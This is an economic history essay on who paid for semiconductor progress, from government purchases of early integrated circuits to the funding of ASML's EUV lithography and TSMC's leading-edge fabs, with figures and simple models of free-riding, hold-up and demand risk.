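In the spring of 1964 Fairchild began selling one of its integrated circuits for less than the separate parts would have cost, and below its own manufacturing cost. It wanted to create a commercial market and had used the same tactic with transistors a few years earlier. The trade magazine *Electronics* (1964) reported that Motorola had been planning its own price cut about a month later. Texas Instruments and Hughes Aircraft accused Fairchild of dumping circuits that couldn't meet government specifications. If they were right, the government was indirectly subsidizing commercial customers, because the cheap chips came from production for government orders.

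Demand responded quickly. Within a year Fairchild had a single order for 500,000 circuits, about a fifth of the industry's output in the previous year. In 1966 the computer maker Burroughs ordered 20 million, twice what the whole industry had sold in 1965. The shift away from military and space customers came faster than even industry insiders had expected. A mid-1964 forecast suggested that these customers might still take 55 percent of output in 1970, but their share was already below that in 1966.

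Commercial computers provided most of the early growth in demand for integrated circuits outside government. Scientific Data Systems, a start-up, shipped the first computer with integrated circuits in 1964, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. The Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success* lists the Burroughs B2500 and B3500 among the first commercial mainframes to use them. IBM did not adopt them until 1969. By 1973 the average price had fallen to $0.63, and consumers were buying integrated circuits inside pocket calculators. Calculator makers also prompted the development of the microprocessor, a chip that holds a computer's whole central processor, which Intel introduced in 1971. The military played no comparable role in the microprocessor's development. By 1978 governments were buying only 10 percent of integrated circuits.

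The government's purchases of integrated circuits grew from $4 million in 1962 to $115 million in 1968, but a fall in its purchases of separate transistors and diodes offset more than a third of that growth. Its total spending on semiconductors rose from $222 million in 1961 to $294 million in 1968, then fell to $201 million in 1973, according to the figures that Slomovic reprints. The industry's total sales rose sixfold between 1961 and 1973, from $565 million to $3.5 billion.

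This is the strongest evidence against relying on a few buyers for long. If the government had remained the only customer and had spent no more than it did, chipmakers would have had less revenue in 1973 than in 1961, even before adjusting for inflation, and could not have paid for increasingly expensive research. The government might have spent more if commercial volumes had not made chips so cheap. But its need for electronics grew with the number of missiles and aircraft it wanted, and it had no reason to double that number every few years.

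The government also lost influence over its suppliers. Within a few years, Fairchild had little interest in the type of circuit the Apollo computer used, and Philco ended up making most of the program's circuits.

### Was government demand necessary?

EEJournal argues that without Hall's decision and NASA's backing, the integrated circuit might have taken up to a decade longer to reach the mainstream. Early sales give this view some support. Commercial customers showed little interest even after Texas Instruments cut its price by more than four fifths. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, decided against integrated circuits for its System/360 computers. No commercial computer in production used them in 1963.

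Kleiman thought it highly unlikely that Fairchild could have launched its cheap commercial line in 1964 without NASA's purchases at higher prices. He also thought that NASA's choice reassured undecided engineers elsewhere, though he admitted that this effect was impossible to measure.

The financial part of his argument is weaker than it looks. Fairchild had about 9 percent of the US semiconductor market in 1963, which implies sales of roughly $55 million. That was more than three times the whole industry's integrated circuit sales that year. Its transistor business could have covered losses on a new product. However, the government was buying about a third of all semiconductors at the time, so some of that revenue was public money.

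Berlin and another historian, Christophe Lécuyer, date the commercial takeoff to Fairchild's price cut and leave Apollo and Minuteman out of their explanation. The size of the orders that followed shows that the price cut mattered, but not that Fairchild could have made the circuits cheaply enough in 1964 without its earlier government orders. Based on the learning curve, a firm that had made only a fifth as many circuits would have had costs about 80 percent higher.

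Other evidence suggests that the government mainly sped up progress. Ginzberg and colleagues describe a 1972 study of 109 technical developments in twelve fields, one of which was integrated circuits. NASA's technical staff identified 366 contributions by the agency to these developments, and the study found that 78 percent of the contributions would have happened eventually without the space programme. The staff had little reason to play down NASA's importance. But the study covered only technical contributions, so it can't show what would have happened if NASA and the military had bought nothing.

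Slomovic considers whether government involvement produced the industry only a few years earlier than the market would have. Telephone companies wanted better switches, and computers were becoming so large that makers would eventually have needed integrated circuits to keep failures down. She does not fully accept this, because new chips prompted people to invent uses for them, and those uses created demand for better chips.

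A delay of a few years seems more likely than a decade. Private firms had paid for the key inventions, several of them could manufacture the circuits, and at least two were preparing to cut prices in 1964. The industry could also have covered the cost of getting started, since the government's $54 million over three years was about 3 percent of US semiconductor sales in that period. But companies lacked a good reason to go first, because a firm that sold at a loss to gain experience would soon have shared the market with its rivals. Government customers solved that problem by paying prices that made early production worthwhile.

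Even a short delay would have been expensive. Ginzberg and colleagues also report an estimate by the consultancy Mathematica that NASA's acceleration of four technologies, including integrated circuits, was worth between $2.3 billion and $7.6 billion in 1974 dollars. The wide range reflects how little anyone knows about how these technologies would have developed without NASA.

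## How was EUV lithography paid for?

Chipmakers that wanted EUV lithography had to put money into it decades before they could use it, whereas the government buyers of early integrated circuits paid high prices for parts that already worked. Intel approved its first large research budget for EUV in 1992, and the first products with chips made using EUV, two Samsung phones, went on sale in 2019.

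### Light from drops of tin

Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer features. When ASML started in 1984, chipmakers were using 436-nanometre light. The most advanced machines before EUV use 193-nanometre light, about fourteen times the wavelength of EUV light.

Hofman (2022) explains in *Making EUV*, a history published by ASML, how the machine produces this light. A generator fires 50,000 drops of tin a second into a chamber. A laser hits each drop twice and turns it into a plasma (a gas of charged particles) about 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. The plasma gives off EUV light, and mirrors direct it onto a mask (a plate that carries the circuit pattern) and then onto the wafer. The light has to travel through a vacuum because air absorbs it, and the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses because glass absorbs it too.

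The hardest problem was making enough light. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, so the machine prints fewer wafers and each one costs more. If a €100 million machine runs 80 percent of the time for five years and prints 125 wafers an hour, its price comes to about €23 each time it prints a wafer. With a tenth of the light, it would print roughly a tenth as many, at about €230 each. ASML needed a 250-watt source to reach 125 wafers an hour, and customers complained publicly for years that ASML was missing its targets.

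Chipmakers also needed masks without defects and new light-sensitive coatings. Engineers kept finding ways to get finer patterns out of the older machines, which made EUV less urgent, even though the older method was slow and expensive. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) cites ASML's estimate that one generation of chips needs nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 without it. In 2005 a conference speaker predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, had expected volume production in 2006, 13 years before it happened.

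### Public laboratories, then Intel

Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented early EUV images in 1986, but his audience largely didn't believe him. The same year, researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories proposed similar work to the US government. The reviewers replied that nobody would ever need to print features of 0.1 micrometres on silicon chips, though today's chips have far smaller ones.

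US defence laboratories already had much of the expertise in lasers and mirrors that EUV lithography needed. A report for Congress, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998), traces EUV lithography to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme of the 1980s. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, estimated that it spent $1 billion on advanced lithography between 1991 and 2005, though some of that probably went to rival methods. The Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, began funding a national EUV programme in 1994 and stopped a few years later in a round of budget cuts.

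Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, had approved $200 million for internal EUV research in 1992. When the department withdrew, Intel paid to keep the laboratory researchers together while it looked for other companies to share the cost.

### The EUV LLC consortium

In 1997 Intel, Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) formed EUV LLC and hired three national laboratories: Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley. Intel's *Government-Industry Partnership To Develop Advanced Lithography Technology* (1997) put the budget at $250 million over three years and called it the largest private investment ever in a Department of Energy research project. The money covered all the laboratories' EUV costs. New American members could join for at least $5 million, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997).

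Micron and the German company Infineon joined in early 2000, and IBM in 2001, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Partners Unveil First Extreme Ultraviolet Chip-making Machine*. The machine, a full-scale prototype, was finished in 2001. The programme ran longer than planned, and Sandia Lab News later put its cost at $300 million.

The members paid for research that might fail, and in return they wanted something other chipmakers wouldn't get. They received the rights to the inventions and access to more than 100 laboratory researchers. According to Dunn's *The EUV-LLC and the systems integration question*, a toolmaker that wanted to build the machines also had to deliver them to members first. These terms would have been worth little if EUV had failed, as many experts expected. In 1997, an industry task force ranked it last of four candidate technologies.

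The member chipmakers didn't make lithography machines, so they had to choose suppliers. They wanted good machines on time and would have bought them from anyone. But taxpayers had paid for the early research, and American toolmakers objected to foreign companies using it. Nikon of Japan already had half the world market. The US government required participants to support American manufacturing and kept Japanese suppliers out.

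ASML, then a much smaller supplier than Nikon, joined EUV-LLC. Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) reported its contract in June 1999, when ASML was also working on two rival methods. In return, ASML promised to build an American factory comparable to its Dutch one, buy 55 percent of the parts for its EUV machines from US suppliers, and share what it learned in its European programme. Public money covered a small share of that programme, with the European Commission contributing $8.68 million, according to Photonics Online's *European Group to Focus on UV Lithography*.

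These restrictions affected the market for decades. ASML bought the American toolmaker SVG in 2001, which left the US without a lithography supplier of its own. VerWey quotes the consortium's former head as saying that excluding Japanese suppliers prevented strong competition in EUV machines. The chipmakers that paid for the research ended up with a single seller of EUV machines. In *National Technology Policy in Global Markets*, Linden, Mowery and Ziedonis (2000) considered the agreement better designed than earlier ones of its kind, but thought it also showed how hard it is to balance political and economic goals.

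Gwyn and Wurm (2008), in *EUV LLC*, are confident that EUV would not have become a candidate for chip production without the consortium, because American research would have stopped in about 1997. Gwyn ran the consortium, so he had a reason to think well of it, and Japanese and European researchers were also working on EUV at the time. But ASML's European programme was just starting, and ASML wanted the American results enough to accept the conditions.

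### Nine more years at ASML's expense

The prototype proved that the method worked, but a commercial machine was still far off. Chip sales fell by 32 percent in the 2001 crash, and most chipmakers cut back, but Intel was still very profitable and kept paying. In 2003 it bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to keep Nikon committed to EUV, and it invested $20 million in Cymer, a Californian company developing EUV light sources.

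In 2001, ASML assigned a small team to build its own prototype, and in 2006 it delivered two prototypes to research centres. In 2010 it shipped the first pre-production machine to Samsung. That machine cost $120 million, although toolmakers had quoted $15 million to $20 million in 2001. Canon had given up on EUV by 2009, and Nikon gave up in 2011.

Government grants covered little of the cost. ASML received €29.5 million in government research credits in 2010 and €17.9 million in 2012, for all its research. Public money also supported a new institute in Amsterdam that studies the physics of EUV light. NWO-I's *ASML, FOM/NWO and UvA/VU plan to establish Institute for Nanolithography* (2013) listed ten-year commitments of about €30 million from ASML, €25 million from Dutch research funders and €12.5 million from two universities.

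Most of the money for EUV therefore came from ASML's profits on older machines. ASML's final customers were chip users worldwide, but few companies bought from it directly. ASML reported that its largest customer accounted for 26.1 percent of its sales in 2012 and 39.2 percent in 2013.

Early revenue from EUV was far below expectations. In 1997 the US Commerce Department relayed an industry estimate that the EUV market could reach $18 billion to $25 billion by 2012. By the end of 2011 ASML had shipped six pre-production machines, which at $120 million each would have brought in about $720 million. Investors who had counted on that forecast to recover their money would have been in trouble, but ASML could wait for EUV revenue because it had another product to sell.

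### What the customers paid in 2012

In July 2012 ASML invited its largest customers to contribute to its research and buy its shares. Intel agreed immediately, TSMC within four weeks and Samsung within seven. Semiconductor Digest's *Intel takes 15% stake in ASML, part of EUV, 450mm development push* (2012) gives the terms for Intel, and ASML announced those for TSMC and Samsung in August.

| Customer | Research pledge over five years | Payment for shares | Stake in ASML |
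|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | €829 million | about €2.5 billion | 15% |
| TSMC | €276 million | €838 million | 5% |
| Samsung | €276 million | €503 million | 3% |
| Total | €1.38 billion | €3.85 billion | 23% |

ASML passed the entire €3.85 billion on to its other shareholders, so none of it paid for research (ASML, 2012). For every 100 shares they held, these shareholders received €918 and kept 77 shares, as if they had sold 23 shares at €39.91, the price the three chipmakers paid. In effect, the chipmakers bought nearly a quarter of ASML from its existing owners.

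Many accounts don't separate the customers' research funding from their share purchases. VerWey writes that ASML's customers funded EUV research in exchange for shares and that Intel committed $4 billion. Intel's research pledge and share purchase together came to about that much, but only a quarter of it was for research.

VerWey also describes ASML as short of cash at the time, but ASML's accounts don't fit that description well. The company made a profit of €1,146 million in 2012, according to Evertiq, and had about €2.4 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2013. It also didn't keep the proceeds of its share sale, as a company desperate for money would have. ASML could probably have continued EUV research at its own pace, but its customers wanted it to go faster and were asking it to take more risk.

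Only part of the research money was for EUV. Intel's €829 million included €277 million for EUV and €553 million for machines that could handle larger, 450-millimetre wafers, which the industry never adopted. TSMC's pledge covered both projects, and Samsung's was for "next-generation lithography technologies". The total pledged for EUV was therefore between €277 million and €829 million, depending on how much of TSMC's and Samsung's money went to it.

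### A quarter of the research budget

The full pledge averaged €276 million a year. ASML expected research costs of about €280 million in the first quarter of 2014, or €1.1 billion at an annual rate. So the customers had promised to cover about a quarter of ASML's research costs, but the money meant for EUV would cover only 5 to 15 percent of those costs.

ASML reported even smaller amounts as income from the programme, between €16 million and €20 million a quarter from spring 2013 to early 2014, or about 7 percent of research costs. At that rate, the income over five years would be less than a third of the pledge. ASML may have recorded the rest later or in another part of its accounts.

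Any estimate of the customers' share of EUV's total cost is rough, because ASML's research figures combine EUV with its other work. ASML spent €7.0 billion on research from 2015 to 2019 and, judging by its rate in early 2014, about €2 billion in 2013 and 2014. If EUV took between one third and two thirds of that €9 billion, it cost €3 billion to €6 billion. Adding €1 billion for ASML's earlier work and another €1 billion for laboratories, consortia and public programmes gives a total of €5 billion to €8 billion.

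Customers paid directly for research, contributing roughly €250 million through EUV LLC and €277 million to €829 million through the 2012 programme. Together, these payments were €0.5 billion to €1.1 billion, or about 7 to 22 percent of the total cost. The true figure could be outside this range, but customers would have had to pay several times as much to cover most of the cost.

This estimate leaves out the chipmakers' own research and the machines they bought before the technology was ready for production. Chipmakers ordered 11 of the next model in 2011, a year before the co-investment deal. Those orders were probably at least as valuable to ASML as the research money, because they showed that customers would buy the machines.

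The rest of the money also came from chipmakers, through ASML's profit margin on ordinary sales, but ASML's shareholders carried the risk of losing that money if EUV failed.

### Why would a chipmaker pay if its rivals could use the result?

The research results were available to every chipmaker, including those that paid nothing. This created a free-riding problem, because each company was better off letting its rivals pay.

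Suppose that speeding up EUV costs €1.38 billion and that each of three chipmakers would gain €1 billion from having it sooner. Together they gain €3 billion, so the research is worth doing. But no company would pay for it alone, since it would spend €1.38 billion to gain €1 billion. If all three share the cost equally, each is €540 million better off, but a company that lets the other two pay is €1 billion better off. If two of them try this, the research doesn't happen, because the third won't pay for it alone.

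EUV LLC dealt with free-riding by keeping some benefits for its members. In 2012, ASML instead sold shares to the companies that contributed, so they would profit when ASML sold machines to companies that hadn't. Later participants got the same basic terms as Intel and could not buy their shares at a lower price, so they had little to gain from holding out. Intel also committed without waiting for the others.

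Some free-riding remained, because ASML stopped looking for contributors once it reached its target and every other chipmaker could still buy the machines. The three participants could tolerate this because they were large enough to benefit even after paying for everyone else. A hundred equal customers would find such an arrangement much harder, since each would gain only a hundredth of the total and could reasonably assume that its own contribution made no difference. Having very few buyers can therefore help with free-riding, which is one part of the funding problem, as long as each buyer is large.

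### The danger of spending first

The hold-up problem arises after a supplier has spent its money on research. Suppose an EUV machine costs €60 million to build and ASML has to charge €100 million to recover its research costs. Once the research is done, that money is spent whether or not ASML sells any machines, so even a price of €70 million is better than no sale. If only three companies can use the machine, they can hold out for a lower price. A supplier that expects this will spend less on research.

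Intel reduced this risk by committing in advance to buy EUV machines for development and production. That made it an anchor customer, one whose early or guaranteed orders make an investment viable. The research payments also helped by leaving ASML with less of its own money at stake.

ASML also said that the shareholdings would align everyone's economic interests, but the effect was weak. If Intel pushed the price of a machine down by €10 million, it would save the full amount and lose only about €1.5 million through its 15 percent stake. Rivalry among the chipmakers probably protected ASML more, because a company that refused to buy could fall behind one that bought.

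The chipmakers faced the same problem in reverse. Once they had designed their factories and chips around EUV, ASML, the only supplier, could charge them more. Owning part of ASML would return some of that extra profit to them.

A chipmaker with enough votes to control ASML could have taken the first machines for itself or delayed deliveries to its rivals. ASML (2012) therefore issued the shares to foundations, and the customers could vote them only in exceptional circumstances. The customers also had to keep the shares for a time, and for six years none could own more than 19.9 percent of ASML. TSMC and Samsung could contribute without worrying that Intel, which had three times as many shares as TSMC, would decide who got the machines.

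### Cymer and Zeiss

ASML depended on a few suppliers as much as its customers depended on ASML. The weakest was Cymer, which was still struggling to make a bright enough light source. In its report for 2012, ASML said that Cymer did not have the resources to finish the work and that buying the company was the only way to avoid further delay. ASML offered $2.5 billion, more than its customers had pledged for research in total, and completed the purchase in May 2013. Cymer already sold light sources for older machines, so only part of the price was a research cost. ASML and Cymer eventually made the new light source bright enough with help from the German laser maker TRUMPF.

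Hold-up and funding risk also arose one step further up the supply chain, between ASML and its supplier Cymer. As an independent company, Cymer would have had to spend heavily on a product with one possible customer. After ASML bought Cymer, ASML paid for the research itself and no longer had to negotiate over the price.

The German company Zeiss is the only supplier of ASML's main optical systems, and it accounted for 27.4 percent of ASML's cost of sales in 2013. In 2016 ASML agreed to pay €1 billion for 24.9 percent of Zeiss's chip-optics subsidiary, to help develop the optics for the next generation of EUV machines. It also promised about €760 million over six years towards the subsidiary's research, equipment and other investments. Intel, TSMC and Samsung had earlier bought shares in ASML and helped fund its research, but the money for their shares went to ASML's former shareholders,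 while ASML's €1 billion went to the supplier.

### High-NA machines

The new generation is called High-NA, after numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can handle. The smallest feature a machine can print depends on the wavelength and the numerical aperture:

smallest feature = *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Here *k* is a factor that depends on the printing process. ASML raised the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 and kept the wavelength the same, so features can be about 40 percent smaller.

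Intel was again the first customer and received the first High-NA machine at the end of 2023. In 2022 ASML expected chipmakers to start using High-NA in volume production in 2025, but sales have grown slowly. ASML (2025) counted one High-NA machine in its sales for the third quarter of 2025. Each machine costs more than $400 million, so to be worth buying it has to save a chipmaker many steps on the cheaper EUV machines it already owns.

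ASML did not need another co-investment programme on the scale of 2012 because it was already selling ordinary EUV machines, but governments have become more interested in funding EUV. *US sets up national EUV center in New York* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that in October 2024 the US government announced $825 million for a research centre with access to ASML's full range of EUV machines. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026) reports a $150 million award to xLight, an American start-up, for a prototype of a different EUV light source. Public money, which paid for the earliest research, is now going to a technology that has already succeeded, largely because governments want more of the supply chain at home.

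### The return on the investment

Once the machines worked, orders grew quickly. By October 2017 ASML had 23 on order at about €100 million each, according to DutchNews' *Chip machinery maker ASML steps up R&D expenditure* (2017). Those orders were worth about €2.3 billion, more than one and a half times the 2012 research pledge. By the end of 2021 customers were using 127 of the latest EUV machines.

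*ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had sales of €11.7 billion and a net profit of €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Sales were €7.5 billion a year earlier. ASML expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for all of 2026. Some customers want to place orders as far ahead as 2030, according to *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026).

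ASML can now pay for its research out of revenue. It reported spending €1.2 billion on research in the first quarter of 2026 and €1.3 billion in the second. In little more than one quarter, it now spends as much as three chipmakers contributed over five years.

ASML's research costs have risen by about 13 percent a year since early 2014, while its sales have grown by about 18 percent a year since 2013. As a result, research costs fell from 20 percent of sales in early 2014 to 14 percent in the first half of 2026. ASML therefore needed less help from its customers even as its research became more expensive. A handful of chipmakers placed the orders, but they could afford them only because people and companies around the world were buying more chips.

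### China as a single sponsor

China is trying to build EUV machines without a commercial market to pay for the early research. The Dutch government bars ASML from selling EUV machines to Chinese firms, so the Chinese government has a strong reason to pay for developing its own. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a government-backed team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

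Chinese chipmakers still relied on older machines in mid-2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes how SMIC, China's leading foundry, and its main customer, Huawei, were adapting these machines to make more advanced chips. Huawei's output was a small fraction of the US-led industry's.

A state can meet the funding condition for as long as it is willing to pay, even if it never sells a machine. Its engineers also know from ASML's success that the tin source and the mirrors can work. But China has to pay for much more than one company's research. ASML reportedly makes only about 15 percent of an EUV machine and buys the rest from suppliers around the world, many of which China would have to replace. China would then have to keep improving its machine to compete with ASML, which spends about €5 billion a year on research and recovers the money from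 its customers.

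## Who pays for leading-edge chip factories, and whose demand lies behind those buyers?

ASML's customers have to earn back the price of its machines from their own customers. At the leading edge, much of that money passes through TSMC. According to Culpium's January 2026 newsletter article *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*, eight of the world's ten largest companies, all but Saudi Aramco and TSMC itself, rely on TSMC to make their chips.

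### What TSMC spends

In 2025, TSMC spent about $41 billion on factories and equipment and about $8 billion on research. The 2024 and 2025 figures below are converted from its accounts into dollars at the exchange rate implied by its revenue.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $90 billion | $122 billion | about $176 billion |
| Research | $6.4 billion (7.1% of revenue) | $7.9 billion (6.5%) | about 7% |
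| Capital spending | $30 billion (33%) | $41 billion (33%) | $60–64 billion (34–36%) |

TSMC says in its annual report for 2025 that it funds nearly all its capital spending with cash from operations and corporate bonds. Operations alone brought in about $73 billion after research costs, 1.8 times what TSMC spent on factories and equipment. TSMC paid investors more than it raised from them, so its outside finance in the funding condition was negative, and it still ended the year with more cash than it started with.

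Customers therefore paid for the factories through TSMC's profit margin. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, was 60 percent in 2025. It reached 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). Part of the increase came from higher prices. Culpium's sources say TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told Apple in August 2025 to expect its largest price rise in years.

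TSMC spends 6.5 percent of its revenue on research, half or less of the chip industry's usual 13 to 17 percent. That figure understates the research behind a leading-edge chip, because TSMC's customers pay for chip design, and toolmakers such as ASML pay for much of the research on chipmaking machines. TSMC spends more on its factories than on research, and the cost of those factories has risen roughly as Rock's law predicts.

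In January 2026 TSMC planned capital spending of $52 billion to $56 billion for the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 'very nervous' about AI bubble concerns despite another record-setting quarter*. It later raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that in October the company raised its sales growth forecast to 44 percent but kept the spending plan the same. At 7 percent of those sales, TSMC's research budget would come to about $12 billion. The final figure may be lower, because in January and February TSMC was spending on research at a rate of about $8 billion a year.

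### Ten customers out of 534

Few companies provide most of this money. The shares below come from the annual reports that TSMC published for 2024 and 2025.

| Year | Ten largest customers | Largest customer | Second largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68% | 23% | under 10% |
| 2023 | 70% | 25% | 11% |
| 2024 | 76% | 22% | 12% |
| 2025 | 78% | 19% | 17% |

TSMC had 534 customers in 2025. The ten largest spent an average of $9.5 billion, and the other 524 averaged about $51 million. The largest customer's share of TSMC's revenue has fallen since 2023, while the top ten's combined share has kept rising.

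Those ten companies could have sustained TSMC's investment on their own. If the other 524 had bought nothing in 2025, TSMC would have lost $27 billion of revenue. Even if it had saved nothing by making fewer chips, its operations would still have brought in about $46 billion, more than its capital spending. A supplier with very large fixed costs can therefore manage with ten direct buyers if they are big enough.

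TSMC's accounts for 2025 don't name these customers, but label the one with the 19 percent share Customer A and the one with the 17 percent share Customer B. Customer A is almost certainly Nvidia. Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a podcast in January 2026 that his company had overtaken Apple as TSMC's largest customer. That leaves Apple, long TSMC's largest buyer, as Customer B.

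If the names are right, Nvidia more than doubled its purchases in 2025 and accounted for 41 percent of TSMC's growth that year. Apple bought 3 percent more and accounted for 2 percent of the growth.

Outside estimates of these shares can be quite inaccurate. In October 2025, Chen and Chen estimated in *TSMC's profit engines* that orders from Nvidia and Apple made up more than 40 percent of TSMC's revenue. TSMC's annual report gives 36 percent for its two largest customers over the full year. DIGITIMES, the research firm that published the article, now expects their combined share to pass 40 percent in 2026.

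### What an anchor customer does for a new process

A chip factory costs nearly as much to own when it is half empty as when it is full. Take a fab that costs $20 billion, which its owner wants to recover over five years, or $4 billion a year. It can make 300,000 wafers a year. Each one sells for $20,000 and costs $5,000 in materials and other running expenses, which leaves $15,000 towards the cost of the fab. The owner breaks even at

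$4 billion ÷ $15,000 ≈ 267,000 wafers a year

or 89 percent of capacity. At half capacity the fab loses $1.75 billion a year. (The figures are round numbers for illustration.)

If one customer orders 180,000 wafers a year before construction starts, the owner has to find buyers for only another 87,000 and can show lenders and shareholders that most of the fab's capacity will be used. This is how an anchor customer makes a new process viable. The order has to come early because a fab takes two to three years to build. Wei pointed out in January that the money TSMC spent on capacity in 2026 would add nothing to that year's sales.

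Early orders also give engineers practice, as government orders for integrated circuits did in the 1960s, and phone processors are especially good to practise on because they are small. In a simple model, the share of chips without a fault is

*e*^(−*D* × *A*)

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the chip's area. If a new process has 0.3 defects per square centimetre, about 74 percent of phone processors of 1 square centimetre work, but only 9 percent of AI chips of 8 square centimetres. When engineers get defects down to 0.1, the figures are 90 percent and 45 percent. Designers of large chips can save some faulty ones by switching off the damaged parts, but they still have good reason to let a phone maker go first.

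TSMC began making Apple's phone processors in 2014. Culpium writes that for most of a decade, Apple was the customer whose demand drove TSMC to spend on new facilities. In 2018, TSMC's sales would have fallen if Apple had not increased its purchases. Apple was also a major early buyer of chips from the 2-nanometre process, which TSMC brought into volume production in late 2025.

TSMC usually builds new fabs for a new process and keeps the old ones running, some for more than a decade. Apple's early orders therefore leave TSMC with a working process and experienced engineers that can later serve smaller customers. Revenue from older processes also helps fund the newest one. 郑 reports that 2-nanometre chips brought in 8 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while the 3- and 5-nanometre processes brought in 61 percent. The newest process was still far from covering its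 own costs, so TSMC needed buyers for several generations at once.

An anchor customer can promise to pay for a minimum number of wafers whether or not it needs them, or it can pay in advance. In the example, a promise to pay for 180,000 wafers would guarantee $2.7 billion a year towards the fab even if the customer's phone sold poorly. A prepayment would also reduce how much the owner had to borrow.

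Whether Apple has done either for TSMC is much less certain than the size of its orders. TSMC's annual report confirms how much Customer B bought. It also states that TSMC has no material contracts outside the ordinary course of business. That statement is evidence against a special deal like ASML's in 2012, but it doesn't rule out minimum purchases or prepayments, which ordinary supply contracts can include. Culpium's account of the 15-year relationship is based on orders, prices and access to capacity. Those are enough to explain why TSMC kept building, because demand from a customer that launches a new phone every autumn is fairly predictable even without a guarantee.

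Apple's position has weakened since then. Culpium reports that Apple now has to compete for capacity, partly because each AI chip takes up so much of a wafer. TSMC's A16 process, which Wei describes as best suited to high-performance computing, is meant to enter production in the second half of 2026. The next process, A14, is also for phones, and TSMC plans to begin volume production in 2028. 张 reports in *台积电法说会* that more customers are involved in developing A14 than were at the same stage of the 2-nanometre process. With enough large buyers competing for capacity, TSMC may not need any one of them as an anchor customer.

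Customers could also build factories themselves. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chipmaking project called Terafab, and TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of the capacity. Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any shared fab. If the talks succeed, the customer would pay a factory cost that TSMC has so far paid on behalf of all its customers.

### The demand behind Apple and Nvidia

Apple and Nvidia each buy somewhat less than a fifth of TSMC's output by value, but the money behind their orders comes from very different sources.

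Apple's demand for chips comes from the people who buy its phones, computers, watches and headphones. This demand is broad and no longer grows much. Apple's product sales grew 3.6 percent in 2025, according to Culpium. Worldwide phone shipments rose about 3 percent that year, according to TSMC, which expected them to fall in 2026 because memory chips had become scarce and expensive.

Nvidia's AI chips go mainly into data centres. A few cloud companies buy a large share of them and rent out the computing capacity, including to AI labs. The labs pay some of the rent from sales and some from investors' money. Cloud companies are also ordering chips to serve customers they expect to have later. Final demand for AI may become as broad as demand for phones, but nobody knows yet how much people and firms will pay for it.

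TechSoda's *TSMC's 2024 Annual Report* notes that TSMC has limited knowledge of who ends up using its chips, so Wei pays attention to his customers' customers. Manufacturing Dive reports that cloud companies have been contacting TSMC directly to ask for capacity. This confirms that they want more chips, but not that users will pay enough to cover the cost.

Orders for data centre chips can also fall much faster than the use of AI. A cloud company buys chips for two reasons, to replace old ones and to expand. If it stops expanding, it needs only the replacements. Suppose AI chips last five years and purchases have been growing by 50 percent a year. The chips due for replacement next year are the ones bought four years before this year, when purchases were much smaller:

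1 ÷ 1.5⁴ ≈ 0.20

So a company that only wanted to maintain its capacity would cut its orders by 80 percent, even if AI use stayed the same. Phone sales would fall much less because most buyers are already replacing an old phone. If phones last four years and sales have been growing by 3 percent a year, sales would fall by about 8 percent (1 ÷ 1.03³ ≈ 0.92).

| | Phone chips | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
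| Customer's share of the foundry's revenue | 17% | 19% |
| Yearly growth in purchases until now | 3% | 50% |
| Product lifetime | 4 years | 5 years |
| Fall in orders if use stops growing | 8% | 80% |
| Loss of revenue for the foundry | 1.4% | 15% |

Buyer concentration is almost the same in the two columns, yet the loss is more than ten times as large for AI chips. The example is deliberately harsh, since growth would more likely slow than stop within a year, and other customers waiting for TSMC's capacity could take some of what is freed. But the example counts only Nvidia. AMD sells similar chips, and Amazon and Google design their own, so orders from several of TSMC's large customers would probably fall together.

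The failure of a direct buyer hurts a foundry less if final demand survives. If Apple lost half its customers to other phone makers, people would still buy phones, and TSMC would probably make many of the processors in them. Similarly, if AMD took sales from Nvidia, much of the work would stay at TSMC. A foundry that serves nearly all the competitors is well protected when one loses sales to another, but not when end users spend less.

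Buyer concentration can fall while the risk stays the same. TSMC notes that more companies are designing their own chips and ordering directly from a foundry. If Google ordered $5 billion of its own AI chips instead of buying Nvidia's, Nvidia's share of TSMC's sales would drop and TSMC would look less dependent on its largest customer, but the money would still come from the same data centres and users.

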